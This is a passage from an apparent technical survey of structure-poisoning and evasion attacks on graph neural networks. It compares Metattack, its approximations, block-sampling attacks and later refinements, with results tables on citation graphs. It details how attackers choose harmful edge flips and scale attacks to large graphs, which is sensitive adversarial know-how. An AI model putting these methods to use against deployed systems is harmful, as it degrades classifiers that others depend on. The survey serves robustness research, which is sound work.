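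On Cora-ML at a 5% budget, the attack makes 399 flips, each requiring 100 steps over 7.9 million matrix entries, for a total of about 315 billion updates. PubMed has 49 times as many entries and needs 2,216 flips, so the attack takes about 270 times as much work. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers and about 1.17 million citations, a 5% budget is about 58,000 flips, and the attack takes half a million times as much work as on Cora-ML. If the attack took ten minutes on Cora-ML, it would take about two days on PubMed and ten years on ogbn-arxiv.

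Memory limits graph size before running time does. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares the size of the full adjacency matrix, at 4 bytes per entry, with the size of a list of only the existing edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB |
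| ogbn-products | 2.4 million | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB |
| ogbn-papers100M | 111.1 million | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB |

Although a model can train from the edge list, an attacker can't work from it directly. Most of the flips an attacker might want are additions, and an absent edge has no entry in the list and therefore no derivative.

An attack needs several matrices of this size at once, for example one for the gradient and one for the normalised graph. Geisler and colleagues report that an attack on PubMed needs around 20 GB, about thirteen times the size of the matrix itself. In a 2026 benchmark of targeted attacks by Ngo and colleagues, two attacks that keep a full matrix, including PGD, ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv, where the matrix alone takes more than 100 GiB.

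The second term in the memory formula, the stored weights, is small for Metattack's linear surrogate. On Cora-ML, 100 copies of 20,153 weights take 8 MB, against 32 MB for the matrix. On PubMed, with 500 features and three classes, they take 0.6 MB against 1.56 GB. But software that differentiates through training also stores intermediate results from every step, and their size depends on the implementation. One that kept a new normalised matrix for each of 100 steps would need 156 GB on PubMed.

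### Dropping parts of the derivative

The meta-gradient is the sum of a direct term, with the trained weights held fixed, and an indirect term for the way the graph changes the weights. The first-order approximation, which Zügner and Günnemann took from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), keeps only the direct term:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{da}\approx\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a}\right|_{\theta_T\ \text{constant}}$$

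The attacker still retrains the surrogate before each flip but treats the resulting weights as constants. Each flip then requires one gradient over the full matrix instead of 100, and no second derivatives. The calculation no longer includes the effect of a flip on the trained weights, which is what distinguishes poisoning from evasion.

The summed approximation adapts a shortcut by Nichol and Schulman (2018). They were looking for initial weights from which a model could quickly learn many tasks, and they replaced the derivative through training with a sum of ordinary gradients along the training path. Zügner and Günnemann take the gradient with respect to the graph instead of the weights, and mix the two losses:

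$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{da}\approx\sum_{t}\left[\lambda\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)}{\partial a}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}(\theta_t,A)}{\partial a}\right]$$

Zügner and Günnemann call the attack A-Meta-Train when $\lambda=1$, A-Meta-Self when $\lambda=0$ and A-Meta-Both when $\lambda=0.5$. Each term in the sum is calculated as if the weights at that step did not depend on the graph or on the previous weights. Zügner and Günnemann concede that the sum has no direct connection to the true meta-gradient, but they justify it as giving the direction in which the loss rose most, on average, over training.

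Their pseudocode, Algorithm 2, begins like Algorithm 1, with pseudo-labels from a surrogate trained on the clean graph. The difference is in the work for each flip:

1. Draw random weights $\theta_0$. Calculate the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to the matrix, and store it as a running total.
2. Take one training step on the labelled nodes.
3. Treat the new weights as constants, so that no derivative passes back through the step.
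4. Calculate the gradient of the mixed loss with these weights and add it to the total.
5. After $T$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, turn the total into scores as before and make the best permitted flip.

The pseudocode sums $T+1$ gradients because it includes the one at the random starting weights, while the formula in the paper's text starts after the first training step. The difference is unlikely to matter much over 100 steps.

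Algorithm 2 needs less computation and memory because it doesn't use the stored weights or any second derivatives. But it still updates a full matrix at every training step, so the time remains of order $TN^2$ per flip and the memory of order $N^2$, and the limit on graph size doesn't change.

The three-node example shows how these shortcuts can rank edges wrongly. The edge L–V joins the labelled node to V and ruins the single weight that every prediction depends on, while the edge U–V harms only U. With the loss on U, the first-order score is 0 for L–V and 0.378 for U–V, so the attacker picks the less damaging edge. A-Meta-Self gives the same scores, and would even with a hundred nodes like U, because L–V doesn't change the loss of any of them while the weight is fixed. A-Meta-Train gives 0.378 to L–V and 0 to U–V, which is the right order. An edge that makes a labelled node fit badly will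 change the weights when training resumes, so the direct gradient of the training loss indirectly indicates damage through the weights.

### Results at a 5% budget

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified, with 100 training steps per flip.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 16.6 ± 0.3 | 28.5 ± 0.9 | 6.4 ± 0.6 |
| First-order | 17.2 ± 0.3 | 28.3 ± 0.3 | 7.8 ± 0.9 |
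| DICE | 18.0 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.3 | 11.2 ± 1.1 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 31.9 ± 0.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 ± 0.4 | 28.6 ± 0.4 | 19.8 ± 0.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 ± 1.2 | 30.3 ± 1.0 | 16.3 ± 2.9 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 ± 1.0 | 34.6 ± 0.7 | 22.5 ± 0.8 |

The first-order attack did almost nothing, and less than DICE's random flips on all three graphs. Doubling the budget raised its result on Cora-ML only to 17.6%. This fits the weight-swap test, in which most of Metattack's damage came through the weights. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues later did considerable damage without differentiating through training. They chose flips against fixed weights, using a better optimiser and losses that waste less of the budget on nodes the model already misclassifies.

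The summed versions did much better. On Citeseer, A-Meta-Train was more harmful than the exact Meta-Train with either 5% or 10% of the edges changed. On Cora-ML, the two were about equally harmful at 5%, but the exact gradient gained more from a larger budget, and at 10% Meta-Train raised the error to 37.3%, against 28.1% for A-Meta-Train. Neither summed version worked well on every dataset. A-Meta-Both had no effect on the GCN for Citeseer, and A-Meta-Train barely beat DICE on PolBlogs.

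The paper has a separate table that compares only the approximations, also at 5%. In it, A-Meta-Train reached 21.2% on Cora-ML and A-Meta-Both 22.5%, which reverses their order in the main comparison. The Citeseer figures in the two tables agree to within 0.3 points. A-Meta-Self appears only in the second table, with 21.8% on Cora-ML and 28.6% on Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann left it out of their main comparison because it was consistently weaker than A-Meta-Both. However, the gaps are only 0.7 and 0.3 points, while A-Meta-Both's own Cora-ML result differs by 1.8 points between the tables, so these results give little reason to prefer either one.

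### Ten training steps instead of a hundred

A third way to save computation is to keep the exact derivative but unroll a shorter training run. With $T=10$, the attack on Cora-ML takes 3,990 training steps instead of 39,900 and stores a tenth as many weights. Zügner and Günnemann tested this at a 5% budget and report the results in an appendix. The next table compares the percentage of nodes misclassified after Meta-Self with each setting.

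| Target | Graph | Clean graph | $T=10$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora-ML | 16.6 | 29.7 | 24.5 |
| GCN | Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.9 | 34.6 |
| GCN | PolBlogs | 6.4 | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| DeepWalk | Cora-ML | 20.3 | 31.5 | 28.1 |
| DeepWalk | Citeseer | 34.8 | 45.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepWalk | PolBlogs | 5.3 | 16.8 | 59.0 |

On Cora-ML, ten steps raised the GCN's error by 13.1 points, while a hundred raised it by 7.9, with non-overlapping confidence intervals of 2.2 and 1.0 points. On Citeseer, the shorter run lost most of the attack's effect on the GCN but had a large effect on DeepWalk, which the longer run hadn't harmed. On PolBlogs, the shorter run was worse for both. For the Column Network, the two settings were within half a point of each other on the citation graphs.

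Gradients through ten and 100 training steps are each the exact derivative of a particular training run of a linear surrogate from one random start. The model the attacker wants to harm has a ReLU, its own initial weights and its own optimiser, and its owner decides how long to train it. The longer surrogate run may or may not resemble that training more closely, so its gradient isn't simply a more accurate version of the gradient through ten steps. The derivative also measures the effect of a very small change to an edge, so it only roughly predicts the effect of adding or removing one. The results on Cora-ML show that an exact gradient doesn't guarantee the strongest attack.

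It makes more sense to treat $T$ as a setting the attacker has to choose, like the loss. Zügner and Günnemann tested only two values with this attack, so the best value is unknown. A real attacker couldn't choose $T$ using test errors, but could hold out some of the known labels, poison the graph with several values of $T$, and see which most harms their own model's accuracy on the held-out labels.

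The summed approximation also works with ten training steps. A-Meta-Both raised the GCN's error on Citeseer to 31.6%, three percentage points more than with 100 steps, and on Cora-ML to 21.6%. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) also uses short unrolling, but for a privacy defence. It takes a meta-gradient through only a few training steps to find a substitute graph on which a network still predicts well.

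### PubMed, the largest graph in the 2019 tests

Zügner and Günnemann estimated that their attacks could handle about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card, and tested this on PubMed. They used A-Meta-Self, which they had set aside as weaker, with 30 training steps per flip and a 5% budget. They reported no result for the exact attack on PubMed.

A-Meta-Self raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE, which uses the true classes to choose flips at random, raised it to 15.3%. DeepWalk's error rose from 21.8% to 27.4%, against 25.1% under DICE. On the Column Network, A-Meta-Self did no better than DICE (16.4% against 16.6%). The 2,216 flips caused about 460 extra errors by the GCN, or one for every five flips, compared with one for every two on Cora-ML. The approximation, the shorter training run and the larger graph could each explain some of the difference, and the experiment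 can't separate their effects.

The loss may also have contributed. Geisler and colleagues noticed that on large graphs, with a small budget, the cross-entropy loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. As Peng and Xu later found for Meta-Self, cross-entropy concentrates on nodes that the model already misclassifies, and an attacker with a small budget can spend most of it on them. Geisler and colleagues argued that the loss should instead favour nodes near the decision boundary. For a node with class scores $z$ and true class $c^*$, they proposed

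$$\tanh\left(\max_{c\neq c^*}z_c-z_{c^*}\right)$$

The tanh is steepest at the decision boundary, where the difference inside the brackets is zero, and flattens out on both sides. For greedy attacks, they preferred cross-entropy computed only over the nodes that are still correctly classified. In a one-step evasion attack on a GCN for PubMed, this loss reduced accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 PubMed experiment with either loss.

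### Filtering the candidate edges

Zügner and Günnemann suggested scoring only a preselected part of the matrix, since few node pairs are promising, but left this for future work. It is difficult to select the pairs without first calculating their scores.

With Meta-Train, an attacker can skip every pair in which both nodes are more than two links from any labelled node, because these pairs always score zero. In a graph where a tenth of the nodes lie within two links of a label, this removes 81% of the pairs. On Cora-ML, where one paper in ten has a label and the average paper has 5.7 links, most papers probably lie that close, so the filter would remove few pairs. Even after filtering, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes.

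Targeted attacks can rule out many more candidate edges, because only edges near the target matter much. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that injects new nodes and considers connecting them only to nodes within $k$ links of a target (its $k$-hop neighbourhood). It also rules out edges between the injected nodes, on the assumption that they add little. Restricting edges to these neighbourhoods would help a global attack much less, because it has thousands of targets whose neighbourhoods together cover most of the graph.

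Even for a single target, a local filter may weaken the attack. SGA, an earlier attack by Li and colleagues, searches only a subgraph around the target. On Cora ML, with a budget of half the target's links, SGA changed the prediction for 51% of targets under evasion, compared with 65% for an attack by Geisler and colleagues that could choose edges anywhere. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the subgraph restriction explains the gap. Model access may also contribute, because SGA used a simplified surrogate while their attack had access to the GCN itself.

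### Sampling blocks of the matrix

Geisler and colleagues' own attack avoids the full matrix by looking at a different random part of it in each round. It is called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). Like PGD, it works with fractional flips, but it stores their values for a block of only $b$ pairs and treats all other values as zero. Each round has four stages:

1. Run the network on the graph with the block's fractional changes added.
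2. Calculate the gradient for the $b$ pairs in the block and adjust their values.
3. Scale the values back so that their sum, the expected number of flips, stays within the budget.
4. Discard the pairs whose value is zero and replace them with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, discard the lowest half.

After a set number of rounds, the attack stops replacing pairs and only refines the values of the remaining ones. It then samples the flips, using each pair's value as the probability of flipping it. The extra memory is proportional to the block size $b$, which must exceed the budget. A block of a million pairs takes about 20 MB in the storage format that Geisler and colleagues use for edges. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, instead flips the pairs with the largest gradients, and its block can be smaller than the budget.

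The search never covers most of a large graph. The papers in ogbn-arxiv form 14.3 billion pairs, so a block of a million is 0.007% of them, and 200 rounds with all-new blocks would cover at most 1.4%. The search still works, presumably because many sets of flips are nearly equally harmful. On Cora ML, with a 10% budget, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD, using the full matrix, reduced it to 66.2%. Block size mattered little on small graphs but more on larger ones, where extra rounds could make up for a small block.

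On ogbn-arxiv, training the network and attacking it for 500 rounds took less than two minutes in total on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. On ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a network that doesn't use the graph. A version of the attack for single targets worked on a graph of 111 million nodes.

All of these global attacks were evasion attacks. Geisler and colleagues note that their methods could also be used for poisoning, but they tested this only on single targets, by training a new model on the graph with the edge flips they had found for evasion. On Cora ML, retraining raised the success rate from 38% to 46% when the attacker could change a quarter of the target's links. For a GCN on ogbn-arxiv, retraining lowered it from 92% to 82% at the same relative budget.

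### Which scaling methods work for poisoning

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a global attack on ogbn-arxiv with blocks of a million pairs, 200 rounds of sampling and 50 of refinement. They attacked a plain GCN and a defence they call Cosine-GCN, which removes edges between papers with dissimilar features. Cosine-GCN looked somewhat robust to flips designed for the plain GCN, but it did slightly worse than no defence against flips designed for Cosine-GCN itself. They poisoned the graph only by transfer and used a single random seed. They suggested using very few steps for an attack that unrolls the training at this scale, citing the appendix results with $T=10$, but did not try it.

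Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, combined sampled blocks with a gradient taken through training. In each round they calculated meta-gradients for the pairs in the block and used them to update the fractional values, where Metattack would have made a single flip. On PubMed with a 5% budget, this reduced a GCN's accuracy from 78% to 12%, while evasion with the same budget reduced it to 41%. Poisoning reduced the accuracy of four other architectures to between 21% and 42%. PubMed has three classes, so the poisoned GCN did worse than random guessing, which would get about a third right.

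This looks far stronger than the 2.6 points that A-Meta-Self achieved on PubMed in 2019, but the experiments were very different. Erdogan and colleagues labelled 20 papers per class, which is 60 of the 19,717 papers, whereas Zügner and Günnemann labelled a tenth. With so few labels, each one has a large influence on the weights, and Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the attack cuts off the flow of information from the labelled papers to the rest. Their attacker also knew the model's architecture and had to harm only the 10% of papers in the test set. Their dataset table lists 88,648 edges for PubMed, which counts each edge in both directions. If they took 5% of that figure as the number of flips, their budget was twice as large as in 2019.

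Poisoning did less damage in the inductive setting, where it reduced the GCN's accuracy from 75% to 68% on Cora and from 67% to 62% on Citeseer. In the transductive setting, accuracy fell to 46% on Cora and 40% on Citeseer. Most of the damage in these experiments therefore depended on the test papers being in the graph that the attacker changed.

Erdogan and colleagues also varied the block size over 125 rounds at the same budget. Very small blocks weakened the attacks because the search covered too little of the matrix, and the gains from larger blocks shrank once the search covered much of it. Their largest graph was PubMed, which is about the largest graph a dense attack could already handle. Their method needs much less memory for the matrix, but they didn't test whether it can poison a graph ten times larger.

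With the full matrix gone, the main obstacle is the memory for the unrolled training. On ogbn-arxiv, the output of one hidden layer with 64 units takes 43 MB, so keeping it for 100 training steps takes 4.3 GB, before counting anything else that backpropagation needs. Unrolling ten steps instead of a hundred would reduce this to 0.43 GB, a much larger saving than on Cora-ML, where it saves only about 7 MB of stored weights.

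It is unclear whether anyone has since run such an attack on a graph as large as ogbn-arxiv. Recent work has applied meta-gradients to other problems, such as poisoning models that predict missing links, as in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025). Among the experiments described here on global poisoning of node classification, PubMed is the largest graph attacked by differentiating through training. The ogbn-arxiv result came from evasion flips.

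## Which edges the attack changes, and attempts to correct its gradient

If harmful edges shared a simple pattern, an attacker could find them without the meta-gradient, and a defender could search the graph for them. Zügner and Günnemann looked for such a pattern in 2019 and found little. Later work found a clear one involving the labelled nodes. Two research groups have also tried to strengthen the attack by correcting its gradient.

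### The edges changed on Cora-ML

Zügner and Günnemann sorted the edge flips that Meta-Self made on Cora-ML by whether the two papers belonged to the same class. The table gives each kind's share of all flips.

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Papers mostly cite papers in their own class, and 86.7% of Meta-Self's flips go against this pattern by joining papers of different classes or separating papers of the same class. Random flips would do so about as often. Of the edges Meta-Self added, 88% joined different classes, and 86% of all possible pairs would be in different classes if the seven classes were equally large. Of the edges it removed, 80% were within a class, and a random removal would hit a same-class edge 81% of the time in a version of Cora-ML with a homophily of 0.81. The comparison is rough because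 the real classes differ in size. The flips also have little effect on homophily. At a 5% budget, flips in these proportions would lower it from 0.81 to about 0.78.

The DICE baseline is a more direct test, because all of its flips mix the classes and not all of Meta-Self's do. DICE still did far less damage, so mixing the classes can't be the whole explanation.

Zügner and Günnemann also compared three structural measures: the distance between the two papers before the attack joined them, the number of links the chosen papers had, and the betweenness centrality of the added edges, which measures how many of the graph's shortest paths run along an edge. None of these clearly separated the added edges from the rest of the graph. The attack tended slightly to join papers that were further apart than average and had few links. The preference for few links makes sense, because a false neighbour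 has more influence on a paper with few true ones. Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes the flips so destructive.

### Flips gather around the labelled nodes

Yoon and colleagues found a much stronger pattern when they checked whether the two ends of each flip were labelled. They attacked Citeseer with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget. The table gives the average number of flips of each kind for Meta-Self and for two versions of PGD, which doesn't differentiate through training. The last row, calculated from the size of the graph, gives each kind's share of all possible node pairs.

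| | Both ends labelled | One end labelled | Neither end labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |
| PGD with a margin loss | 7.0 | 55.0 | 115.5 |
| Share of all pairs | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Meta-Self made almost no flips between two unlabelled papers, although such pairs make up four fifths of the total. Citeseer has 211 labelled papers in this split, so the attack made nearly one flip per labelled paper. DICE chooses pairs without regard to whether the papers are labelled, so most of the edges it adds must join two unlabelled papers. A version of DICE that flipped only edges of labelled papers would show how much of the difference in damage comes from this choice, but neither study includes that test.

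To explain the pattern, Yoon and colleagues split the meta-gradient into two parts. If $f$ stands for the surrogate's predictions and $a$ for one entry of the matrix, then

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{da}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left[\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}}_{\text{(i)}}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_T}\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{d}{da}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)}_{\text{(ii)}}\right]$$

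Part (i) produces the direct term. Part (ii) produces the indirect term and, in the notation of the recursion, is the sum of $M_t+H_t\,d\theta_t/da$ over the training steps. Only edges near a labelled node can affect (ii), which is why Yoon and colleagues call it "the bias towards training nodes".

A small calculation shows why the flips touch labelled papers directly instead of landing one link away. Suppose every paper has three links, and the attacker links a labelled paper to an off-topic paper. After two rounds of averaging, the off-topic paper's words enter the labelled paper's features with weight 0.08, and the words of its three original neighbours enter with weight 0.045 each, for a total of about 0.21. If the attacker instead links the off-topic paper to one of the labelled paper's neighbours, only the off-topic paper's own words reach the labelled paper, with weight 0.045, about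 a fifth of the direct link's total.

Yoon and colleagues tested in two ways whether part (ii) causes the uneven spread. First, they removed it by training the surrogate once and then freezing its weights. The attack then made more flips between unlabelled papers and fewer around labelled ones, but did less damage than Metattack. Second, they labelled a larger share of the nodes. Relative to the number of existing edges of each kind, flips between unlabelled nodes generally became more common and flips around labelled nodes less common. Their explanation is that with more labelled nodes, more edges can alter the training loss. They also measured the size of both parts over a ten-step training run. Part (i) was about equally large for all three kinds of pairs, while part (ii) was much larger for pairs that included a labelled node.

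These studies make a good case that (ii) causes the pattern, but they don't show that the pattern is a mistake, which the word "bias" suggests. The exact derivative includes (ii), and an attacker can change the shared weights only through the labelled nodes. Yoon and colleagues accept that differentiating through training makes the attack stronger, but they claim that Metattack misses some flips between unlabelled nodes that would do a lot of harm.

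### A surrogate that also trains on unlabelled nodes

Their attack, Metacon, brings the unlabelled nodes into the surrogate's training without needing their classes. It makes an altered copy of the graph, for example by dropping some edges at random, and predicts class probabilities on both versions. Let $p_u$ be the prediction for node $u$ on the original, $\hat{p}_u$ the prediction on the copy, and $s$ the cosine similarity of two predictions. Write $r_u=s(p_u,\hat{p}_u)$ for the similarity of the node's own two predictions. The contrastive loss of an unlabelled node is then

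$$\ell(u)=\ln\left(1+\sum_{k\neq u}\left[\exp\left(s(p_u,\hat{p}_k)-r_u\right)+\exp\left(s(\hat{p}_u,\hat{p}_k)-r_u\right)\right]\right)$$

Training with this loss makes the two predictions for the same node more alike and the predictions for different nodes less alike. The surrogate minimises the usual cross-entropy on the labelled nodes plus $\lambda$ times the sum of $\ell(u)$ over the unlabelled ones. An edge between two unlabelled nodes now affects the training gradient, so the edge's score includes its effect on the weights. The attacker's loss stays the same.

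The added loss has to push the surrogate towards the same goal as the victim's training, or the attack will be optimised against the wrong model. Yoon and colleagues prove that the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy when the surrogate is linear, the classes are balanced and the average predictions on both graphs agree. Real citation graphs don't have balanced classes, so the experiments are more convincing than the theorem. They also show that spreading the flips more evenly isn't enough. When Yoon and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing the graph's edges, which also involves the unlabelled nodes, the attack became weaker on three of four graphs. On Citeseer, a GCN's accuracy after the attack rose from 65.9% to 70.2%.

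The contrastive loss compares every pair of nodes, which raised the memory needed on Cora from 5.5 GB to 22.4 GB. A second version, Metacon-D, avoids these comparisons and needs 6.3 GB. It keeps the predictions on the two graphs close together, makes each class's probability vary across nodes, and reduces the correlation between classes.

At a 5% budget, Metacon-D lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points more than Meta-Self did. The largest difference was on Citeseer, where accuracy fell to 63.9% with Metacon-D and 65.9% with Meta-Self. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.5 to 1.3 points, so the difference on Cora-ML, 75.7% against 76.4%, may be noise. Yoon and colleagues also attacked GraphSAGE, which treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours', and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Metacon-D still did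 more damage on the citation graphs, but Meta-Self did slightly more to both models on PolBlogs. Yoon and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and the share of dropped edges but ran the competing attacks with the settings from the original papers, which could explain some of Metacon-D's lead.

They also attacked a Reddit graph with 231,443 nodes, many more than PubMed has, by cutting it into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes, attacking each piece and combining the flips. Changing 0.05% of the edges lowered accuracy from 95.17% to 95.04% with Meta-Self and to 94.94% with Metacon-D. The attack can therefore run on a graph of this size, but changing so few edges had almost no effect.

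### Errors from large jumps and unstable surrogates

Two years earlier, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) had tried to correct other errors in the gradient. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* introduced their attack, AtkSE, short for "attacking by shrinking errors".

One error comes from the size of a flip. Metattack uses the slope at an edge's current value, as if that slope held all the way from 0 to 1. In the three-node example, this gave 0.378 for a flip that raised the loss by 0.5. Liu and colleagues plotted the slope over the whole interval for four edges. It changed smoothly, and the starting value was too high for three of the edges and too low for the fourth. They replace it with an average over the interval:

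$$g_{uv}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv}\ \approx\ \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda}\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|_{A_{uv}=s\lambda}$$

With a step of $\lambda=0.2$, the method calculates the slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Doing this for every pair would take too long, so it first uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist the 64 most promising flips, then calculates the average only for those, 16 at a time. For the edge U–V in the three-node example, the five slopes average 0.525, much closer to 0.5.

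Liu and colleagues weaken the correction by not retraining the surrogate at the intermediate values. The weights stay fixed while the edge changes, so the integral is just the change in loss that the flip would cause in an already trained model. An evasion attacker needs this quantity, but it is zero for the edge L–V, which does its harm entirely through training. AtkSE therefore uses gradients to find promising flips, then ranks them by a quantity that leaves out the damage to the weights.

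Another error comes from the surrogate's random initial weights. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. One averaged about 0.007 and the other about 0.004, and flipping the first did more harm. But the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trains the surrogate only once may rank the edges in the wrong order. Averaging over several trainings would fix this but multiply the computation. Liu and colleagues instead add 0.8 times the running total from the previous flip to each new gradient, reasoning that one flip changes the graph only slightly.

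This momentum mixes in gradients from earlier versions of the graph. In the three-node example, the score for adding U–V falls from $+0.378$ to $-0.622$ once L–V is in place. With momentum it would be $-0.320$, which is too high but still negative, so the attacker would correctly not add the edge.

Gradients also fluctuate when the node features change by tiny amounts. On Citeseer, whose features are zeros and ones, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 was enough to make an edge's gradient unstable. AtkSE averages the gradient over five copies of the graph, each with slightly different noise in its features. Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose the amount of noise for each graph and checked that it had little effect on classification accuracy.

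At a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.3 points more than Meta-Self. Against GraphSAGE, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than Meta-Self on Cora and 0.1 points more on Citeseer, but by 1.5 points less on PolBlogs. Liu and colleagues also removed the three corrections one at a time, and each removal reduced the damage to the GCN's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. They rank momentum as the most useful correction, but the differences are too small for this ranking to be very reliable.

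### Which loss should the attacker use?

Even an exact gradient leads to poor edge choices if the attacker uses the wrong loss. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, by the same group, addresses this with an attack called GraD. A node's cross-entropy is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to its pseudo-label. The derivative with respect to $q$ has size $1/q$, so a node with $q=0.1$ gets a weight of 10, four times that of a node with $q=0.4$.

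In a two-class example from Liu's group, removing an edge lowers one node's $q$ from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves a neighbour's at 0.6. The first node is now misclassified, so the attacker should turn to the second, but cross-entropy gives the first node three times the weight of the second. Each further flip against the first node lowers its $q$ and raises its weight but doesn't change the accuracy.

GraD multiplies each node's cross-entropy by $q$ and treats that factor as a constant, which cancels the $1/q$. This is equivalent to lowering the sum of the probabilities themselves:

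$$\min_{\hat{A}}\ \sum_{v\in V_U}Z_{v,\hat{c}_v}$$

The margin loss of Geisler and colleagues has the same purpose. It is the tanh of the gap between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong class and the right class. For a problem with two classes, the table compares the three losses by the size of a node's gradient with respect to the surrogate's class scores, as a multiple of the gradient for an undecided node.

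| Loss | $q=0.1$, misclassified | $q=0.5$, undecided | $q=0.9$, safely classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Probability (GraD) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tanh of the margin | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

In plots by Liu's group, nodes with middling confidence had the largest gradients under GraD. The group describes GraD as giving all nodes equal importance, which is true of the derivative with respect to $q$, but $q$ also responds most to a change in a node's scores when the node is undecided. The larger gradients help the attacker, because an edge flip can still change the predictions for those nodes.

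GraD otherwise works much like Meta-Self, using the same linear surrogate and flipping one edge at a time. At a 5% budget, it lowered a GCN's accuracy by 1.2 points more than Meta-Self on Cora-ML and by 6.3 points more on PolBlogs. On PolBlogs, the gap was 12.6 points for a GAT, but GraphSAGE lost less accuracy to GraD than to Meta-Self. Liu's group also compared a GCN's confidence after each attack. Meta-Self left many nodes either safely classified or far beyond the decision boundary, and GraD left fewer of both. So the new loss seems to spread the budget as intended.

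### A search that uses no gradient

The evolutionary attack *EvA* needs no gradient, so it can use any measure of success as its objective. It keeps a population of possible sets of flips, tests each one on the model, and combines and randomly alters the best. On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, a GCN's accuracy was 78.9% when the search used cross-entropy as its objective and 54.0% when it used accuracy, with the rest of the search unchanged. Keeping cross-entropy but restricting the random changes to useful parts of the graph lowered accuracy only to 72.5%. In a comparison of three objectives, accuracy did slightly better than the margin loss, and both used the budget much better than cross-entropy.

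They also looked for cases in which the gradient wrongly predicts the effect of flipping an edge. For one node at a time, they sampled pairs of possible edges and compared the predicted effect of each flip with the real one. For every node in Cora-ML, they found several flips that moved the loss in the opposite direction from the one predicted, or pairs of flips that each moved the loss one way but together moved it the other. This doesn't show how often such errors affect the few flips that an attack makes.

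All of this evidence concerns evasion, which is what *EvA* studies. The weights stay fixed during evasion, so the experiments can't measure errors in the part of the meta-gradient that runs through training. Metattack also avoids some of the trouble with pairs, because it recalculates the gradient after every flip.

The size of *EvA*'s advantage also depends on the setting. In the inductive setting on Cora-ML, with a 15% budget, *EvA* reduced a GCN's accuracy to 37.7%, against 52.7% for the block-sampling attack PR-BCD, which used the margin loss. In a transductive test with the same budget, *EvA*, PR-BCD and a third attack left the GCN's accuracy between 58.7% and 60.8%. Metattack works in the transductive setting, so the large inductive gap doesn't reliably show how much relying on gradients weakens it.

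A search like this could in principle be used for poisoning, though none of the experiments in *EvA* test this. Each candidate would need its own training run, so the published settings of 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds would require 512,000 runs, or about six days at one second per run. The attacker would also need a substitute for test accuracy, such as accuracy on pseudo-labels or held-back labels.

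### Do the gains hold elsewhere?

Yoon and colleagues' comparison is an outside test of AtkSE and GraD. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost to each newer attack than to Meta-Self at a 5% budget. A negative number means the newer attack did less damage than Meta-Self.

| Attack | Who tested it | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtkSE | Its developers | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
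| AtkSE | Yoon and colleagues | −2.6 | −4.2 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| GraD | Its developers | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| GraD | Yoon and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Metacon-D | Its developers | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

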